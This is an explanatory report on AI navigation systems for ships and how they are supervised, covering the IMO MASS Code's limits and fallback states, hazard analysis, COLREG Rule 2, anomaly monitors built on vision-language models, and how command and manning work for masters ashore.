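# Training crews and holding operators responsible when AI ship navigation meets conditions it was not built for

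## AI navigation systems at sea and the people who supervise them

An AI navigation system is software that detects the traffic around a ship, plans how to avoid collisions, or steers. Some systems advise the officers on the bridge, and others act on their own while people aboard or ashore supervise them. Promoters in Japan and Norway cite a shortage of seafarers, and those in Japan also hope for fewer accidents. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, an article on the Japanese programme, attributes about 80% of maritime accidents to human error, though such a figure leaves out the accidents that crews averted.

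Designers build each AI navigation system for certain conditions, and sooner or later a ship meets others. A person then has to take over, and if the takeover goes badly, someone has to answer for the result. A hypothetical 120-metre coastal container ship, supervised from shore and travelling at 12 knots, covers about 370 metres, or three times its own length, every minute.

### From sensor to rudder

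The software works in a loop that starts with the sensors. Radar measures the distance and bearing of whatever returns an echo. A receiver picks up Automatic Identification System (AIS) radio signals, in which most larger ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. Cameras show details that radar cannot, such as a vessel's type or the colour of its lights, and satellite positioning places the ship itself on an electronic chart.

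Detection and tracking turn these readings into a list of objects. The software finds a vessel in the radar picture or camera image, works out which echo, image and AIS signal belong together, and follows the object long enough to estimate its course and speed. If it merges two boats into one, or loses a small boat among the echoes from waves, the later steps use a traffic picture that looks complete but is wrong.

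The next step is to assess the risk of collision. The usual measure is the closest point of approach, which is how near the other vessel will come, and when, if neither changes course or speed. If r is the other vessel's position relative to one's own ship and v is its relative velocity, the time to the closest point is t = −(r·v)/|v|², and the distance then is |r + vt|. Suppose the example ship steers north and its radar shows a vessel 4 nautical miles further north and 3 miles to the east, steering west at 9 knots. The formula gives a time of 20 minutes and a distance of zero, so the ships will collide unless one of them changes course or speed.

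A planner then searches for a manoeuvre that leaves a safe distance, stays out of shallow water and obeys COLREG, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. In the example, the other vessel approaches from starboard, so the container ship must give way. An immediate 30-degree turn to starboard takes it behind the other vessel with about 1.6 miles to spare. The system sends the new heading to the autopilot and repeats the loop to check that the manoeuvre is working. These calculations assume that the other vessel holds its course, but fishing boats often change course while working.

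The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, groups the work of navigation under four headings in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*: voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring. Software may do any one of these tasks while people do the rest, so there is often no single answer to whether a ship is autonomous.

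An advisory navigation system displays the risk and perhaps a suggested course, and the officer decides what to do. Other systems send the steering command themselves. IMO reserves the term "autonomous navigation system" for software that can navigate without human intervention under specified conditions. Bad advice has no effect until an officer follows it, although an officer who relies on the display may also miss a danger that it omits. If a system that steers the ship misjudges a crossing vessel, the ship turns the wrong way or holds its course until a person steps in.

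### Where the people are

On most ships that carry AI navigation software, the crew stays on the bridge. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, from June 2026, describes most recent ventures as "assisted navigation", meant to strengthen the bridge team. The classification society DNV has type-approved a product from the Korean supplier Avikus, and the shipbuilder HD Hyundai fits it as standard on new ships. The Japanese shipping line NYK (2025) ordered a car carrier with an autonomous navigation system for delivery in March 2026 and planned to test the system on commercial voyages.

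A trial in Rotterdam went further while keeping a crew on the bridge. The Letitia, a 135-metre inland container ship, left its berth, sailed through port traffic and docked at another terminal under software control. According to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*, the skipper remains ultimately responsible and can intervene at any moment. Software can therefore control a ship even when its bridge is crewed. However, the run was a demonstration on inland waters, so it is weak evidence of how the same system would cope with waves and open-sea traffic.

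Avikus and the shipping company Polaris are also studying whether a 325,000-tonne ore carrier could sail with its bridge unattended for part of an ocean passage, where traffic is light. The Maritime Executive reports that Polaris will use the ship's operating data and crew response times to decide where the unattended stretches should begin and end. This is a design study, and no ship yet operates this way.

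Japan has gone furthest with ships that a shore centre supports while a crew stays involved. Four ships in the MEGURI2040 programme, which the Nippon Foundation finances, passed government inspection as autonomous vessels between December 2025 and 25 March 2026: the ferry Olympia Dream Seto, the container ships Genbu and Mikage, and the roll-on roll-off ship Hokuren Maru No. 2. The programme has shore centres that can support several vessels at once, according to the Nippon Foundation (2026). One is in Nishinomiya, near Kobe, and another travels on a trailer. During the ferry's demonstration in December 2025, the mobile centre analysed the weather and watched the ship's equipment for abnormalities, according to the Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026). On 27 March 2026, the Nishinomiya centre supported Genbu in Tokyo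 and the ferry in the Seto Inland Sea at the same time.

Genbu is the nearest real counterpart to the invented ship. It is 134.9 metres long, has a gross tonnage of 5,689, and has carried containers between Kobe and Tokyo as an autonomous vessel since 30 January 2026. Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* describes its navigation as equivalent to "Level 4", meaning fully automated voyages without human intervention in designated waters. Mynavi News' *新造定期内航コンテナ船「げんぶ」、世界初・自動運転レベル4相当での商用運航を開始* (2026) explains that the project borrowed the label from the car industry for convenience, because the IMO was still discussing definitions for ships. The label describes what the software can do in those waters, but not how many people are aboard or how far they rely on it. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that the ferry's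 company, for example, intends to make full use of the autonomous functions only once its crew knows the system better.

Norway's Marit shows that a ship can be ready to sail without a crew before the authorities are ready to allow it. Its owners had it built to cross the Oslofjord with no one aboard. When Krogness described it in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, it still carried two people, pending final approval, who could take control if necessary.

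Ships with nobody aboard are mostly small and do not carry freight. Krogness's example is Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed under remote control from shore. It replaces a much larger offshore ship and, according to the article, cuts emissions by 90% and crew needs by 75%. A cargo ship cannot shrink in that way because it still has to hold the cargo. Its savings depend on one shore crew overseeing several ships, which requires software that navigates by itself most of the time. IMO (2026) acknowledges that fully crewless and remotely operated ships are still few, although trials are increasing.

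### Who does what

A conventional ship has a master, officers who take turns on watch, and a company that operates it. Remote supervision adds more people in more places, and the software adds a supplier whose design decisions affect every watch.

| Party | Job |
|---|---|
| Master | The one human responsible for the ship at a given time, aboard or ashore |
| Watch officer | Keeps the lookout and navigates for a set period under the master's orders |
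| Remote operator | A qualified person who runs some or all of the ship's functions from ashore |
| Remote operations centre | The place away from the ship from which remote operators work |
| Company | The firm responsible for running the ship, including its procedures, staffing and training |
| Flag administration | The government authority of the state where the ship is registered; it approves the ship and its manning |
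| Supplier | Designs the AI navigation system, documents its limits and provides software updates |

One firm seldom fills all the commercial roles. Genbu was built by the Kyokuyo shipyard, is managed by Ikous and is operated by Suzuyo Marine, according to MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026). The transport ministry inspected the ship, checking among other things that the sensors and the software that plans avoiding routes work properly. The ship was also certified by ClassNK, a classification society, which is a private body that surveys ships against technical rules. In practice, insurers and lenders insist on these societies' certificates, according to Mynavi News. Under the MASS Code, a separate firm may manage the remote operations centre if the flag administration agrees. After an accident, an investigator may therefore have to check the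 records of four or five organisations to find out why a ship turned late.

### The rules these ships sail under

Four older instruments govern this work whether or not a ship carries AI. SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, sets standards for how ships are built, equipped and operated. STCW, the convention and code on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping, sets minimum qualifications for crews and rules for standing watch. COLREG, the regulations for preventing collisions, sets the rules for keeping a lookout, giving way, and showing lights and signals. The ISM Code requires the company to run a documented safety management system of procedures, responsibilities and checks.

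The IMO wrote its instruments assuming that every ship would have at least a minimum crew aboard. The MASS Code supplements them where that assumption fails. It covers cargo ships subject to the first chapter of SOLAS and their remote operations centres. The U.S. Coast Guard gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage, and the IMO asks governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. The Code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, government ships on non-commercial service and, for now, passenger ships such as the Olympia Dream Seto.

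The MASS Code applies to a cargo ship only if the ship uses autonomous or remotely operated technology, that technology augments or replaces work the crew would otherwise do, and the flag administration judges that the other instruments are impracticable or insufficient for it. A ship whose software only suggests a course will usually remain a conventional ship, and its officers will be subject to the conventional rules. If one function is autonomous, the Code applies to that function even with a full crew aboard.

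The Code's definitions are based on "modes of operation", which describe whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are aboard. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) instead presents the Code as covering four degrees of autonomy, from decision support for a crew aboard to a ship whose own systems determine its actions, but that scale belongs to the IMO's earlier review of its regulations. The distinction matters in practice because a ship can change mode during a voyage. It may steer itself along the open coast and hand steering to a person at the harbour entrance.

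The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its 111th session in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032, but that timetable may slip. According to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations called it unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, and the working group that kept the dates conceded that they were ambitious.

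During an "experience-building phase" in the years between, governments and industry are supposed to report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The committee agreed in May to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework. Members have since been invited to send proposals to the 112th session, which will be held in London, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). Until that session meets, the phase has no reporting template and no specification for the database that is to hold the results. Delegates also asked in May that the phase examine the competence of masters and remote operators, on which there is still little evidence from service.

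### Three senses of "not built for"

A ship can meet conditions its software was not built for in three ways, and each leaves the supervisor with a different task.

The ship may meet conditions beyond a known limit. Suppose the example ship's documents permit autonomous steering up to a certain wind strength, and the wind rises past it. Because the designers knew about the limit, they could program the software to detect the breach and raise an alarm. The MASS Code calls for such detection as part of a wider scheme of limits and prepared responses. The supervisor's difficulty is acting on the alarm in time.

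A component may fail while wind, traffic and position are all within limits. For example, the radar may stop, ice may cover a camera, or the satellite link to shore may drop out. Designers can foresee many of these failures and prepare for them. A dead radar is easy to detect, but one that keeps delivering slightly wrong bearings is much harder to detect because the software still receives data in the expected format.

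The ship may also meet a situation that nobody listed. Suppose a tug crosses ahead of the example ship with a barge on a long towline. The tracker reports two vessels with open water between them, so the planner picks a course through the gap, across the towline. The ship is within its limits, every component works and no alarm sounds. Any mariner would recognize a tow, but it still counts as unlisted if the designers left it out of their specifications and tests. Only a supervisor who looks at the scene itself, and not just at the software's summary of it, has a chance of noticing the danger.

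Prepared responses work best for known limits and foreseeable failures, because designers write them for conditions they have already identified. Of IMO's terms, "systemic failure" comes closest to describing an unlisted event, since its definition includes unforeseen interactions between parts of a system. A problem can also change category during an incident. An iced-over camera is an ordinary fault on an empty sea, but if the tug and barge then appear, the software has lost the one sensor that might have shown the towing lights.

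## Setting out what the system can and cannot handle

A company that wants approval for a ship under the MASS Code must first document the ship's limits. The main document is the concept of operations, which describes the ship, the functions that software performs, the people who supervise those functions and the conditions in which the arrangement should work. Every step of the approval is based on this document, and IMO provides a template for it in annex 2 of the Code. The limits are then entered in a record permanently attached to the ship's safety certificate. The remote operations centre keeps a copy so that its staff use the same figures as the surveyor.

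### Limits for each system and for the ship

Each autonomous or remotely operated system has an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it works as intended. For software that identifies vessels in camera images, the domain might be visibility above two nautical miles and a clean lens. Designers also record the malfunctions they expect, how far the system depends on a person, and what must be in place before anyone switches it on. Under the Code, the system should be able to detect whether it is still inside its domain.

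The operational envelope covers the whole ship. It sets out where the ship may sail, in what weather and traffic, with what connection to shore, and how people and software divide the work in each mode of operation. It can be narrower or wider than the overlap of the individual systems' design domains. An autopilot may cope with 20 metres per second of wind, yet the envelope may stop at 15 because wind on the stacked containers pushes the ship sideways. The envelope can also extend beyond one system's domain, since radar may partly replace a blinded camera. It has to allow for all "reasonably foreseeable" degraded states, so the designers must decide in advance which losses of capability the ship can tolerate.

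A ship is in a degraded state when one of its systems has left its design domain but the ship as a whole can still operate within its envelope. If the ship cannot stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state, such as slowing down, holding position or anchoring. The designers decide in advance when the ship enters a fallback state, what it does there and how it returns to normal operation, and all of these must be testable. The fallback state must not itself create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need several independent fallback states available at any time.

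When the ship has left its envelope and no predefined fallback state covers the case, the company activates a contingency plan. Under the Code, a system is in an "unsafe state" if degraded performance has taken it outside the envelope and it has not reached a fallback state, or if it is exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident. The second condition does not refer to the envelope, so it can apply to a ship whose readings are all within limits.

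Paragraph 9.6.2 of the Code, on redundancy, uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps operating at reduced performance after a failure. Paragraph 8.3.3 calls that a degraded state as long as the ship remains in its envelope, and under 8.4 a fallback state begins only when the ship leaves the envelope. The mismatch could confuse people during an incident. A supplier that follows 9.6.2 might program a "fallback" alert for one lost camera, while the company's procedures reserve that alert for a ship outside its envelope. Chapter 8 agrees with the Code's own definitions, so the company would do well to adopt its meaning and hold suppliers to it.

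### Limits for the example ship

Annex 2 lists the kinds of limit to consider but gives no values. Its example for traffic is "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", and the applicant must justify the value of X. The figures below are illustrative. They assume that the example ship has a satellite link and, near the coast, a mobile link, and that the remote operator sees the surroundings through the ship's own cameras and radar.

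| Condition | All systems working | One forward camera out |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Up to 15 metres per second (29 knots) | Same |
| Visibility | At least 2 nautical miles | At least 4 nautical miles, daylight only |
| Connection to shore | No gap longer than 30 seconds | Same |
| Ships within six nautical miles | Up to 12 | Up to 6 |

At 12 knots the ship covers two nautical miles in ten minutes, but if another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, they close that distance in five. They close six miles in fifteen minutes. The traffic limit is a crude measure because it doesn't account for where the ships are. Twelve ships spread evenly over a circle of six-mile radius have more than nine square miles each, but twelve bunched in the fairway ahead may leave no gap.

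Suppose a forward camera fails on a clear afternoon with four ships nearby. The camera system has left its design domain, but the ship still meets every limit in the right-hand column, so it is in a degraded state. If three more ships then come within six miles, the ship leaves its envelope even though nothing else has broken. The certificate record has room for this variation between normal and degraded states. A company that writes only one set of limits would have no basis for deciding when a damaged ship must stop.

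Fog that cuts visibility to half a mile takes the ship outside its envelope and into a fallback state. The prepared response might be to slow to six knots, sound fog signals, stay in water the designers have checked and alert the remote operator. A sensor aboard measures the fog only once the ship is in it, so the Code's examples of alerts include one for a critical system that is about to exceed its design domain. In this case, that alert would require a forecast or a measurement of conditions ahead. Whether the fog takes the ship outside its envelope also depends on how the company wrote the envelope. With a crew aboard and an approved mode in which they navigate by radar, the same fog would only end autonomous steering.

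The effect of losing the satellite link depends on where the ship is. Near the coast, the ship still has the mobile link but no backup, so it is in a degraded state. Farther out there is no second link, and the ship is outside its envelope after 30 seconds, in which it travels about 185 metres. The fallback then has to run on instructions stored aboard, because nobody ashore can send any. Under the Code, a ship should also notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state. It cannot do this without a link, so the shore centre must treat the loss of contact as the alert.

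The company might choose going to a waiting area as the first fallback and anchoring as the second, and the certificate record should list them in that order. If the link fails in a narrow channel where the ship cannot safely do either, the contingency plan applies. Under the plan, the centre might warn the coastal traffic service and send a tug.

Now suppose the ship approaches twenty wooden fishing boats at night. They show no lights, transmit no AIS signal and lie among drifting nets. The wind is light, visibility is eight miles and the satellite link works. The radar tracker follows five of the boats and discards the other echoes as waves. The traffic count comes from the same software, so it is five, well under the limit of twelve. The nets are not detected. By the Code's definition the ship is in an unsafe state as it heads for the fleet, but no limit has triggered, no system reports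 leaving its design domain, and the log shows normal operation.

A main risk of supervised ships is that the software fails to detect an object and so raises no alarm to alert the operator, according to *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020), a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency. In the arrangement studied, one bridge operator watched three ships, so that person could not be relied on to spot the object unaided.

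The company can reduce this risk with a limit that does not depend on detecting the boats. For example, it could prohibit autonomous navigation at night in known fishing grounds during the fishing season. The ship can check whether this rule applies from its position and the date. The rule protects the ship only where someone has anticipated the fleet.

### Finding the hazards

Chapter 7 of the Code covers the risk assessment behind these limits. Assessors consider hazards within the intended envelope, including fire, cyber incidents and faults caused by interactions between parts of the system. They look at single failures and at foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as ice covering every camera. Designers should remove hazards where they can and otherwise add independent layers of protection, with more layers where the risk is greater. IMO does not prescribe an assessment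 method but refers to several, including STPA and RBAT.

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision. They then draw the control structure, which for the example ship runs from remote operator to navigation software to autopilot to rudder, with sensor readings flowing back. For each command in the diagram they ask how it could be unsafe. A turn to starboard is unsafe if

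- the software does not order it when a vessel is crossing from starboard;
- the software orders it when a net lies to starboard;
- the order comes too late;
- the ship returns to its old course before the other vessel is clear.

Finally, the analysts work out why each case might happen. The software could steer into the net because its traffic picture has no category for fishing gear. Every component would be working as designed, so a search for broken parts would miss the problem. However, STPA does not estimate how likely the accident is, and the analysts still have to think of the net themselves.

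EMSA's Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) is meant for autonomous functions that are hard to assess because there is little accident data on them. The analyst breaks the voyage into functions, records whether a person or software performs and supervises each one, and considers what could go wrong and how bad the outcome could be. The analyst then judges which independent safeguards would still prevent the accident. A risk is harder to accept when the outcome is severe and the safeguards are few or weak.

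A remote operator may be a less independent safeguard than they seem. Øie and colleagues point out that remote operators rely largely on the same input data as the ship's control system. If the software misses a boat in a camera image, an operator watching the same image may miss it too. Øie and colleagues recommend using several types of detection equipment that work independently of each other, chosen partly for how well they help the operator recognise objects.

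Their own study shows how such lists are made. Industry experts met for a two-day workshop and went through the navigation functions of three identical ships on a route between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn. The team then built a fault tree, a diagram that traces a collision back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The method is sound, but its results depend on who attends. Software and control engineers might never mention the unlit boats that a local fisherman would probably bring up in the first hour.

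The Code limits much of the work to what is "reasonably foreseeable" and does not define the phrase. This limit leaves out events nobody imagined and combinations the assessors dismissed as too unlikely. It can also leave out things local mariners take for granted but never put in a document the designers read. The Code calls for assessors with relevant expertise who meet the flag administration's requirements. For a coastal route, the assessors should include people who have sailed it at night.

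### COLREG Rule 2

Even a thorough list of hazards would not cover everything the collision regulations (COLREG) require. The first part of Rule 2 denies a ship, its owner, its master and its crew any excuse for neglecting a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen, or the special circumstances of the case, may require. The second part requires them to consider all dangers and special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels involved, that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. The MASS Code gives autonomous ships no exemption from COLREG and no privilege over conventional ships.

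Programmers already struggle with the more concrete rules. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the 41 rules lack measurable quantities for deciding whether a manoeuvre complied. Rule 8, which *Aeolus Ocean* (2023) reproduces for a navigation simulator, calls for action "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship". Designers can replace such words with figures, such as a passing distance of one mile, and test the software against them. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) presents a planner for the rules on overtaking, meeting, crossing and each vessel's duties, but not for Rule 2.

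No comparable figure exists for the ordinary practice of seamen. An officer who sees two people hauling a line over the stern of a small boat will slow down and leave room behind it, because the line probably has a net on the end. A designer can add that precaution to the software once somebody points it out, but the rule covers any precaution the situation may require, so no list of precautions can be complete.

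It is also hard to specify when the system should depart from the collision rules. When two ships meet head-on, each must turn to starboard. But if a fishing boat lies close on the container ship's starboard side, that turn could cause a collision, and Rule 2 allows another manoeuvre if it is necessary to avoid immediate danger. A planner must therefore be able to depart from the head-on rule, but doing so too readily would also be dangerous because the oncoming ship expects a turn to starboard. To get this right in every case, a specification would have to define immediate danger for any arrangement of ships, shoals and fishing gear.

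Unlike conventional planning software, a human officer can apply general knowledge of boats, people and weather to a scene that never came up in training. Officers can therefore work without a complete specification. Examiners test their judgement on a sample of situations, and courts assess it after an accident. The Code also requires software to have an explicit and well-defined design domain, which an open-ended duty does not fit. The practical course is to specify and test what designers can measure, and to assign the remaining judgement to a person. That person needs to know that something unusual is happening, and needs enough time and information to exercise that judgement.

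### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Software can easily compare a wind reading with a limit, but it is much harder to check whether a scene resembles those a machine-learning component was trained on. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-guided aircraft landing, explains that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. The limits written for the whole system may therefore not match the limits of the training data. In the fishing example, visibility of eight miles satisfies the written limit even if the training images contained no unlit wooden boats.

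*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes two cases. A Chinese traffic sign in front of a car designed for Europe is outside the car's design domain. Other scenes are inside the domain as written, but the trained model does not cover them adequately because it only approximates the domain. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such cases by measuring how much a new input differs from familiar data.

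Results for monitoring the ship's own motion look good. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) presents ODDIT, which uses a computer model of a vessel to predict when the vessel's state will become abnormal. ODDIT separated normal from abnormal states almost perfectly across the tested vessels and at different levels of sensor noise, though extreme rudder angles made detection harder on the small Remus 100. It had yet to be tested on real operational data. A monitor of this kind could detect that the container ship is drifting or responding strangely to its rudder, but it would not detect the fishing fleet, because the ship moves normally until it reaches the nets.

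Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, applied vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, to unusual scenes around the vessel. Because these models learned from vast amounts of internet data, they may recognise a hazard that no maritime designer listed. The proposed system has a fast monitor that raises an alert and a slower stage that chooses a manoeuvre for the vessel to follow until a person takes control.

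The monitor has a model describe each camera image in one sentence and converts the sentence into a list of numbers, e. It compares e with the lists eᵢ from 1,000 ordinary images and calculates an anomaly score:

s = 1 − maxᵢ (eᵢ·e)/(|eᵢ||e|)

The score is near zero if at least one ordinary scene has a very similar description. The researchers set the alarm threshold at 0.2375, which 95% of the ordinary images scored below. In their test, the monitor flagged all 10 images edited to show hazards, such as a burning dock and floating containers, and about 4% of 100 ordinary images.

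Ten hits out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 70%. The 4% false alarm rate is also a problem, because the monitor handles one image every one or two seconds and would therefore raise a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds on average. The false alarms would probably come in clusters, since consecutive images are alike, but no operator could work with anything near that rate.

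After an alert, the second stage draws as many as 15 short, straight paths on the camera image, all of them over open water. A vision-language model selects one or has the vessel hold its position. The researchers tested this on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The fires and signs were AI edits of real images. At least 11 people judged the options for each scene, and a choice counted as acceptable if 60% of them had marked it acceptable.

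| Method | Acceptable choice (95% interval) | Among the best choices | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting | 68% (52–80) | 48% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning setting | 60% (45–74) | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% (35–65) | 13% | None |
| Always hold position | 45% (31–60) | 38% | None |

The best model did better than the fixed rules, but the intervals overlap and 40 scenes from one harbour are a small sample. The best model still made an unacceptable choice in about a third of the scenes. The models were better at describing a scene than at acting on it. The highest average score for understanding was 0.87 out of 1, although the judge was itself a GPT-5 model, which compared the answers with a human-written description. Most serious misunderstandings involved small objects. Models mistook a diver's flag or a distant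 swimmer for a buoy, and some then gave sensible-sounding advice to slow down without recognising the danger.

Christensen and colleagues also simulated the chosen paths in the ten fire scenes. After 60 seconds, the vessel was on average 3.5 metres farther from the fire, whereas staying on course brought it 4.3 metres closer. They also ran the manoeuvre stage five times on a real five-metre vessel in a sheltered harbour, with a person ashore taking over by joystick. The sequence from alert to takeover worked each time, but the researchers raised the alert by hand, so these runs did not test detection. The model took about 30 seconds to select a path.

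A ship at sea would travel much further during those delays than the test vessel. The test vessel moved at one knot after an alert and would cover 15 metres in 30 seconds. The example ship would travel 185 metres in that time, and about 100 metres during the 16 seconds that the best model needed in the harbour scenes. The test system held the vessel's position by default whenever the model failed to answer. A 120-metre container ship cannot simply do this, because it needs a considerable distance to stop and then drifts if it lacks suitable thrusters.

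It is also unclear whether such a system would qualify as a fallback under the adopted Code. Christensen and colleagues designed it to fit the 2024 draft, so it uses only pre-approved types of movement and allows immediate human override. The adopted text requires a fallback's conditions, actions and procedure to be predefined and testable. The designers define the possible paths, but the model chooses among them based on a scene the designers may never have tested.

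The models date from 2025, and newer ones may recognise more and respond faster, but they would still need an image that shows the hazard. The experiments did not cover night, rain, spray or glare, and an ordinary camera records very little of unlit boats in the dark. To avoid the fishing fleet, a company would have to rely on other sensors, restrictions by area and season, and a supervisor who knows where the boats are likely to be.

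## Deciding who is in command and how many ships one person supervises

Someone must have the authority to change the example ship's route to keep it away from a fishing fleet. The master has that authority, and chapter 14 of IMO's MASS Code retains the role of master even when nobody is aboard. The Code is less clear about how many ships one master or remote operator may supervise. That number largely determines whether supervision from shore saves money and whether anyone is free when a ship needs help.

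### One master at a time

A human master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times, whichever tasks the software performs. The master should have the means to intervene and should receive the ship's alerts at all times. Navigation software may draw up or propose changes to a voyage plan, but it should not be able to use the plan until the master has checked and approved it.

Several masters may command the ship during one voyage, but only one at a time. The master may be aboard or at a remote operations centre, but should be aboard if anyone else is.

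This last rule is awkward if taken literally. If the example ship is waiting at anchor with nobody aboard and a technician arrives by launch to repair the radar, a master would have to come along. The Code's chapter on search and rescue seems to assume that people can be aboard without a master, because it calls for people rescued from the water to have a way of communicating with the remote operations centre. An uncrewed ship that has just picked up survivors would have no master on board. The company and the flag administration would do well to settle such cases before the ship enters service.

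One person may be both master and remote operator. British guidance for small uncrewed workboats, *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators*, counts the master among the remote operators. The MASS Code's definition does not rule this out for larger ships. Combining the posts saves a salary, but in an emergency the same person has to both handle the ship and direct the response.

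Where crew and remote operators share a watch, the Code calls for clear lines of authority between them. *The MASS Code* (Ramidi, 2026), an opinion piece by a specialist in ship operations and risk, recommends a written map of who may change the voyage plan, override the software, declare a communications emergency or let the ship continue in a degraded mode. For the example ship, the map might allow any remote operator on watch to override the software at once, but require the master's consent before the ship resumes steering itself.

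### Handing over command

Before taking responsibility, an incoming master ashore needs enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. The Code defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings and the condition of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. Familiarity takes longer. A master who has never handled the ship cannot learn in a short briefing how far it drifts in a crosswind, so the company has to arrange the preparation beforehand.

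The Code does not list what the briefing should contain. For the example ship it might cover

- position, course, speed and nearby traffic, including any manoeuvre in progress;
- which tasks the software is performing and who is supervising them;
- failed systems and the limits that apply as a result;
- the fallback states available at this point of the route, and the conditions ahead;
- the state of the connection to shore.

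A new master needs to know which systems have failed because failures change the limits. A master who doesn't know that a forward camera has failed could let the example ship continue with nine ships around it when the limit has dropped to six.

Suppose a crew takes the ship out of harbour and leaves by launch. The master should be aboard while anyone else is, so command passes ashore when the last person leaves, and the shore master has to be ready by then. If briefing the shore master takes fifteen minutes, a ship moving at 12 knots covers three nautical miles, and the company has to allow for that distance when it chooses where the crew gets off. A cautious procedure would keep the launch alongside until the shore master confirms taking command.

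Command is separate from control, which is the ability to operate the ship. A master can remain in command for a whole shift while control moves from one remote operator's desk to another. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays aboard and ashore should show which one has control. Whoever takes control must receive the necessary information, and the ship must not be without control during the transfer, even if a failure at the remote centre caused it. Remote operators taking over a watch need the same awareness and familiarity as an incoming master.

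Night watches are harder to arrange ashore. The master of a conventional ship sleeps aboard, so the watch officer can call the master to the bridge within minutes. The Code allows a master to be aboard or at a remote operations centre, so a master ashore cannot go home to sleep while in command. The company can provide a bed at the centre or employ masters in shifts. Shifts add at least two changes of command a day, and the outgoing master may leave something out of each handover.

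### Manning documents

Three documents set out how many people a supervised ship needs. The task allocation summary comes first, during design approval. It describes which tasks people perform and which the software does in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, in enough detail for the flag administration to judge the workload. An extract for the example ship might look like this.

| Task | Normal operation | One forward camera out | Engine-room fire |
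|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout | Software, with regular checks by a remote operator | Remote operator, continuously | Remote operator, continuously |
| Collision avoidance | Software | Software, after the remote operator approves each turn | Remote operator |
| Machinery and fire-fighting | Software monitors | Software monitors | Remote engineer, directed by the master |

In normal operation, the ship takes up part of one person's time. It needs that person's full attention when the camera is out, and the fire requires three people. A company that staffed only for normal operation would have too few people to put out the fire.

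The minimum safe manning document, which conventional ships already carry, turns the summary into a list of posts to fill. Under the Code, the remote operations centre also needs one for each ship it operates, and the document states whether someone aboard or ashore fills each post. It should cover every mode of operation and account for degraded states, fallback states, emergencies, fatigue and hours of rest. The Code does not cover other working conditions ashore, because IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed that the labour and social issues of remote operators are for the International Labour Organization to address.

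A centre that operates several ships also needs an overall plan, called a master plan, for watchkeeping and other tasks across all of them. Every flag administration that has issued a manning document for one of the ships must approve the plan, so if five ships fly three flags, three administrations have to agree to it.

An administration can check the master plan to see whether the company has counted the same person more than once. Five manning documents may each require one qualified navigator ashore, and the Code does not state whether one navigator can satisfy all five. An administration that looked only at its own ship's document might believe that the navigator worked only for that ship.

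Approval to control one ship does not automatically extend to a second. The Code gives the example of a centre whose remote operators are approved to control one ship, where adding another may require a review of the original assumptions. The centre's certificate record also has space for restrictions, including human limits and the number of control stations. An administration could therefore use the record to limit each remote operator to, say, three ships, although the Code sets no such limit.

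### The dispute over several ships per master

The savings from moving command ashore depend heavily on how many ships share a master. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one master on duty ashore around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave and illness. A conventional ship typically needs about two masters, one aboard and one on leave. If every ship kept its own master, moving command ashore could require more masters than before. If one master on duty commanded five ships, the minimum would fall to 0.84 masters per ship.

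IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session* records an April 2023 meeting held to settle questions common to three IMO committees. The group agreed that a master may be responsible for several autonomous ships at once "under certain conditions", but left the committees to define those conditions. The Maritime Safety Committee later concurred, also without defining them.

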